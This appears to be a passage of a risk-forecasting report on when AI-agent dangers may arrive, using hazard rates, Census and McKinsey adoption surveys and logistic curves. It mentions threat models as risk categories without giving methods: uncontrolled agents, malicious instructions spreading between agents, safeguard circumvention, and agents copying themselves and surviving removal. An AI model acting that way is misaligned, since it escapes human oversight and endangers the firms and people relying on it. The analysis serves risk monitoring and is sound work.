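Suppose agents gain some dangerous ability in January 2027. Six months later, 1,000 permissive deployers have such an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident with it. Together they would average one serious accident a year, so the expected date of the first is July 2028. But the range around that date is wide. There is a 5% chance of an accident by 20 July 2027, a 50% chance by mid-March 2028, and a 10% chance of none by October 2029.

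If the 1,000 deployers adopt the agent at a steady rate over a year instead of all at once, the date by which the chance of an accident reaches 50% comes six months later.

For a mishap with a hazard rate of 100 a year, the expected wait is less than four days, so the first case comes almost as soon as permissive deployers have the agent. If a disaster has a hazard rate of one per century, getting the agent a few months earlier or later hardly affects when the disaster is likely to happen, and nobody could predict the date accurately even if they knew the hazard rate exactly.

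Ordinary customers can give a new model dangerous access on the day it is released. People who want to misuse it may have to wait several months for an open-weight equivalent, unless the original model's safeguards fail sooner. The risk from uncontrolled agents may begin before release, because developers run their new models before anyone else does, as OpenAI did before the breach of Hugging Face.

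Tests of a model help show when a capability arrives, but what an agent can do also depends on its tools. Most large developers let agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. Programmers publish small programs called MCP servers that each give an agent one or more tools. The tools Stein collected came from these servers, and they can give some warning of what agents will soon do more widely. For example, an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude and eight months before OpenAI built one into ChatGPT.

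General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a computer, made up 14% of the tools in Stein's data but 45% of downloads. But Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures, and warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

We also can't tell from the tools how closely people supervise the agents. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervened. More powerful tools can therefore make a serious accident possible sooner, but the hazard rate after that depends on how many deployers remove such limits.

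### What adoption surveys measure

To judge when many-deployer risks will arrive, most people start with surveys of how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular one, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The firms surveyed expected the share of firms using AI to reach 22% within six months.

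*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census results from the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of firms using AI at 21.8% for the two weeks to 26 July 2026 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. The latest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November. At these rates, most firms use no AI, let alone agents.

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the Census survey with one of workers and one of business executives. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people about their organisations' use of AI, including agents.

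| Survey and date | Unit | Definition of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Same | Firms, weighted by employment | Same | 32% |
| Census, two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Firms | Same | 24.6% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers | Generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | 78% |
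| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | Scaling agents in one or more functions | 40% |
| Same | Smaller organisations | Same | 22% |

Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because of who the surveys represent. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so these small firms dominate a count of firms. Firms with 250 or more employees are only 0.9% of firms, but they employ 56% of workers and are the heaviest users of AI. A survey that weights firms by employment, or asks workers directly, therefore gives a higher figure even if everyone answers accurately.

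The wording of the survey question also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it began asking about use in any business function, measured use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, to about 12%, presumably because many manufacturers used AI in offices and not on production lines.

The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that a presidential order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new wording caused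 these changes. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so AI use may not have fallen.

Surveys of small firms disagree even more. Willison's average of six Census surveys up to 4 October puts AI use at 23.3% among firms with one to four employees. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts it at 66% among small businesses, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). A Goldman Sachs survey found 86%, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but its respondents had all been through the bank's programme for small businesses and were probably keener on new methods than most owners.

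The figures for AI use include uses that don't involve agents. A shop that asks a chatbot for a slogan and a bank that lets thousands of agents process payments would both answer "yes" to the Census question. McKinsey did ask about agents, which it defined as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The share of large organisations scaling them rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function.

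Nearly nine in ten of the organisations in McKinsey's survey regularly used AI, so they aren't typical. Even among the smaller ones, 22% were scaling agents, which is slightly higher than the share of all US firms that used any AI in the same weeks. The 22% figure therefore can't be an estimate of agent use in the whole economy.

### When might most firms use AI?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, on which the *odds* of use (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) grow by a constant factor each period.

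Suppose 18% of firms use AI at one reading and 22% do eight months later. The odds rise from 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, to 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28, an increase of 28.5%. At 60% use, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, about 5.3 times the odds at the second reading. If the odds keep growing by 28.5% every eight months, 60% of firms would use AI about 53 months after the second reading. If that reading is from July 2026, the date would be around the end of 2030.

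Small errors in the readings change this date by years.

| Assumption | Time from the second reading to 60% |
|---|---|
| Readings of 18% and 22% are exact | 4.4 years |
| True values were 17% and 23% | 2.9 years |
| True values were 19% and 21% | 9.2 years |
| Readings are exact, but use levels off at 70% of firms | 6.1 years |
| Readings are exact, but use levels off at 50% of firms | Never |

Errors of one percentage point are plausible. The Census figure fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two consecutive surveys early in 2026, and it's unlikely that so many firms stopped using AI in two weeks. Averaging several surveys reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct any bias from AI users being more or less willing than others to answer. That bias could matter a lot, because Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10% of businesses responded.

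The choice of period matters as much. The growth in the Census readings from mid-November 2025 to early May 2026 implies reaching 60% in early 2032, while the faster growth between mid-July and early October implies October 2028.

Over shorter periods, firms' own plans may be a better guide. TechInformed (2026) describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms' forecasts in 2023 were much too high.

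### Why dependence could come much later than use

The Survey of Business Uncertainty found that 78% of workers were at firms that used AI in 2025, but there was little sign that the economy depended on it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

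Adoption sets an upper limit on how much work agents can do. If firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, and work is spread in proportion to employment, agents can do at most 32% of all work. They would reach that limit only if those firms gave them all their work. If agents did 5% of the work at each firm, they would do 1.6% of all work. Low adoption can therefore rule out economic dependence on agents across the whole economy, but high adoption can't show that it has begun, because firms may give agents only a little of their work.

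AI use was still fairly shallow in early 2026. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace them. Of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

The loss of staff who can take over from AI is harder to forecast than AI use. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but when McKinsey asked again in 2026, only 14% reported that it had. In the Census data, 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Even firms that stop hiring keep many of their skilled staff for years. If 15% leave each year, about half are still there after four years.

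Suppose firms employing 60% of workers use agents by 2030, those firms hand over half of their work to agents by 2033, and by 2035 too few experienced people remain to take that work back. The economy becomes dependent on agents in 2035. If adoption had reached 60% two years earlier and nothing else had changed, the date would still be 2035. The order could be different, since a shortage of trained people could come before agents do most of the work.

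Asking firms how many days they could serve their customers with every agent switched off would be more useful than asking how much they would miss AI. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 78% of the small businesses that used AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth, but a business can grow more slowly for years without being dependent in the sense that matters here.

Correlated failure could come earlier than dependence because it may take only a minority of firms in critical positions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. According to Willison, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% early in 2026 to 40.7% by October. A logistic curve through those two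 figures reaches 60% in late 2027, about three years before the curve for all firms in the earlier illustration. Among very large finance firms, 50–60% already used AI at the beginning of 2026.

These figures are useful only for choosing which sectors to examine first. To estimate when a correlated failure will happen, one would need to know when enough payment companies, hospitals and power suppliers will rely on the same model for essential work without a working fallback. The estimate would also need to include the expected wait between that date and an actual failure.

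Gradual disempowerment is even harder to date, because nobody knows the threshold at which it begins. Military budgets and purchasing decisions would be a better guide than business surveys to when AI agents might replace soldiers and officials.

### Dating mixed risks

The timing of a mixed risk depends on two dates, when the first attempt happens and when conditions allow an attempt to do widespread harm. Suppose people release two malicious instructions a year that can spread from agent to agent. If R, the average number of agents that each infected one infects, rises from below 1 to 1.6 at the start of 2029, about 64% of releases lead to a large outbreak, as in the earlier example. The expected wait for a large outbreak is then 1/(2 × 0.64) years, or about nine months, so one would be likely during 2029 or 2030.

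Halving the number of releases would lengthen the expected wait by another nine months, whereas keeping R below 1 would prevent large outbreaks. For this risk, knowing when agents become closely connected is therefore more important than knowing when somebody first releases a malicious instruction.

The same method works for theft through other people's agents, except that the second date is when enough agents can both read strangers' messages and make payments that the theft becomes profitable. The adoption rate helps estimate that date only if surveys count those agents separately from the ones that draft reports.

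### Low adoption, early incidents and quiet periods

Low adoption is weak evidence that accidents or misuse are far away, because a few hundred permissive firms can be enough to cause them. The Census survey leaves out farms, governments and private individuals, so it would also miss hobbyists and most criminals.

An early incident, in turn, is weak evidence of dependence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 2% or 20% of firms use agents. In the earlier example with 200 permissive firms, the chance of a serious accident within a year was 86% at the lower rate and would be nearly 100% at the higher one. Hearing of an accident should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of 20% adoption only from 50% to about 54%. An outage that stopped hospitals from treating patients for a week would be much stronger evidence, because it would show directly that people couldn't take over.

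Quiet periods are the easiest to misinterpret. Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how common an event could be when nobody has seen one yet. If independent events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So after T years without an event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T.

Even when the rule works, it gives less reassurance than people might expect. Two years without a disaster rule out only rates above 1.5 disasters a year, and ruling out a rate above one per decade would take 30 years without a disaster.

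The rule also requires a constant rate, and the rate for AI agents probably won't be constant, because their capabilities, the access people give them and the number of deployers are all changing. If the rate of disasters doubles every six months, the expected number in the next year is 3.2 times the expected number in the past two years combined. Two years without a disaster would then be consistent with an average of up to 9.6 disasters in the next year, compared with 1.5 if the rate were constant. Even if the rate had been doubling at that pace for decades without a disaster, the upper limit would only fall to 9, because nearly all the risk would have been recent.

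If a disaster requires an ability that agents gained only last month, the relevant quiet period is one month, however long people have used agents without trouble. The rule then excludes only rates above 36 disasters a year. On the other hand, if suppliers have just introduced better defaults, the future rate may be lower than the past record suggests.

The most recent months should not count as free of incidents, because companies often disclose them late. And if a shared cause would make every firm's agent fail in the same week, a million firms without a disaster provide little more evidence than one.

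### Could a jump in capability bring the dates together?

Firms might adopt a much more capable agent quickly, and so come to depend on it soon after the first serious accidents. The agent could also do some of the work that slows adoption, such as connecting itself to a firm's old software. Stein found signs of this in the share of new MCP servers that programmers created with AI help, which rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

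If a jump in capability tripled the growth rate in the earlier illustration, use would reach 60% in about 18 months instead of four and a half years. Regulators would have much less time, but the first accident or attack could also come sooner, since permissive deployers can start without reorganising. The interval between that first incident and 60% use would be shorter, but it would not disappear.

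So far, firms have responded to better models fairly gradually. The length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling roughly every six months, but the Census measure of AI use took almost 11 months to rise from 17.3% to 24.6%. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the McKinsey survey, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. This is only partly reassuring, because adoption grew faster in the summer of 2026 than in the spring, and past models may not have been good enough to replace whole teams.

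The objection is most convincing for new companies. A new lender that never hires loan officers has no staff to lose and no old methods to fall back on. If such companies grew quickly and drove older lenders out of business, a sector could become dependent on agents before most existing firms had finished adopting them. How quickly new companies take market share could therefore matter more than the percentage of old ones that report using AI.

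### Severe harm may need different capabilities

The first accident may also be a poor guide to when a catastrophe will happen. An agent needs only an access token with broad permissions to delete a company's database. To cause a catastrophe, it might need different abilities, such as evading skilled defenders for months or carrying out physical work.

If catastrophes were just ordinary accidents with worse luck, we could estimate their rate from the number of ordinary accidents. For example, if there were ten serious accidents a year and one in 1,000 was catastrophic, the expected wait for a catastrophe would be 100 years. But if a catastrophe requires an ability that no agent has yet, its expected rate is zero today and could be much higher than one per century once the ability exists. Counting less severe accidents doesn't help estimate when agents will gain that ability or how often catastrophes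 will happen afterwards.

This is a good objection to using a single date for "accidents" or "misuse". Each level of harm needs its own capability date, access delay and hazard rate. Although few-deployer risks can arrive while adoption is low, they don't have to come first. In the earlier example, if agents gained some catastrophic ability only in 2038, the economy could already have depended on them for three years.

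### What to watch

The most useful indicators change before the harm occurs. Some of the indicators below are already available, such as tool downloads and the gap between open-weight and closed models. Others would require firms or regulators to collect new data, especially on how long essential services could operate without agents. The last column lists figures that are easy to find but could mislead.

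| Risk | Indicators to watch | Figures that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Downloads of general-purpose tools that can change things; share of agents with access to live data and no effective check; near misses per 1,000 sessions | Share of firms using AI |
| Misuse | Abilities of open-weight models; cost of a successful attack; how quickly people get past a new model's safeguards; how quickly hospitals and small firms install fixes | Business adoption; number of attacks "linked to AI" |
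| Uncontrolled agent | Tests of whether agents can copy themselves and survive removal; time between an agent's first unauthorised action and a person stopping it | Number of disclosed incidents, which rises when developers search harder |
| Attacks on or through other people's agents | Number of agents that read strangers' messages and can send messages or pay; average number of agents that each infected one infects | Total number of agents |
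| Correlated failure | Share of critical services in each sector that rely on one model without a tested fallback; how often different models make the same mistakes | Number of model suppliers; average adoption across the economy |
| Economic dependence | Share of essential work that agents do without a person; number of people who could take it over; results of drills with the agents switched off | Share of firms that say losing AI would hurt them |
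| Gradual disempowerment | Labour's share of income; share of taxes that comes from wages; number of people who must cooperate before a government can use force | Rising wages, which could precede a collapse |
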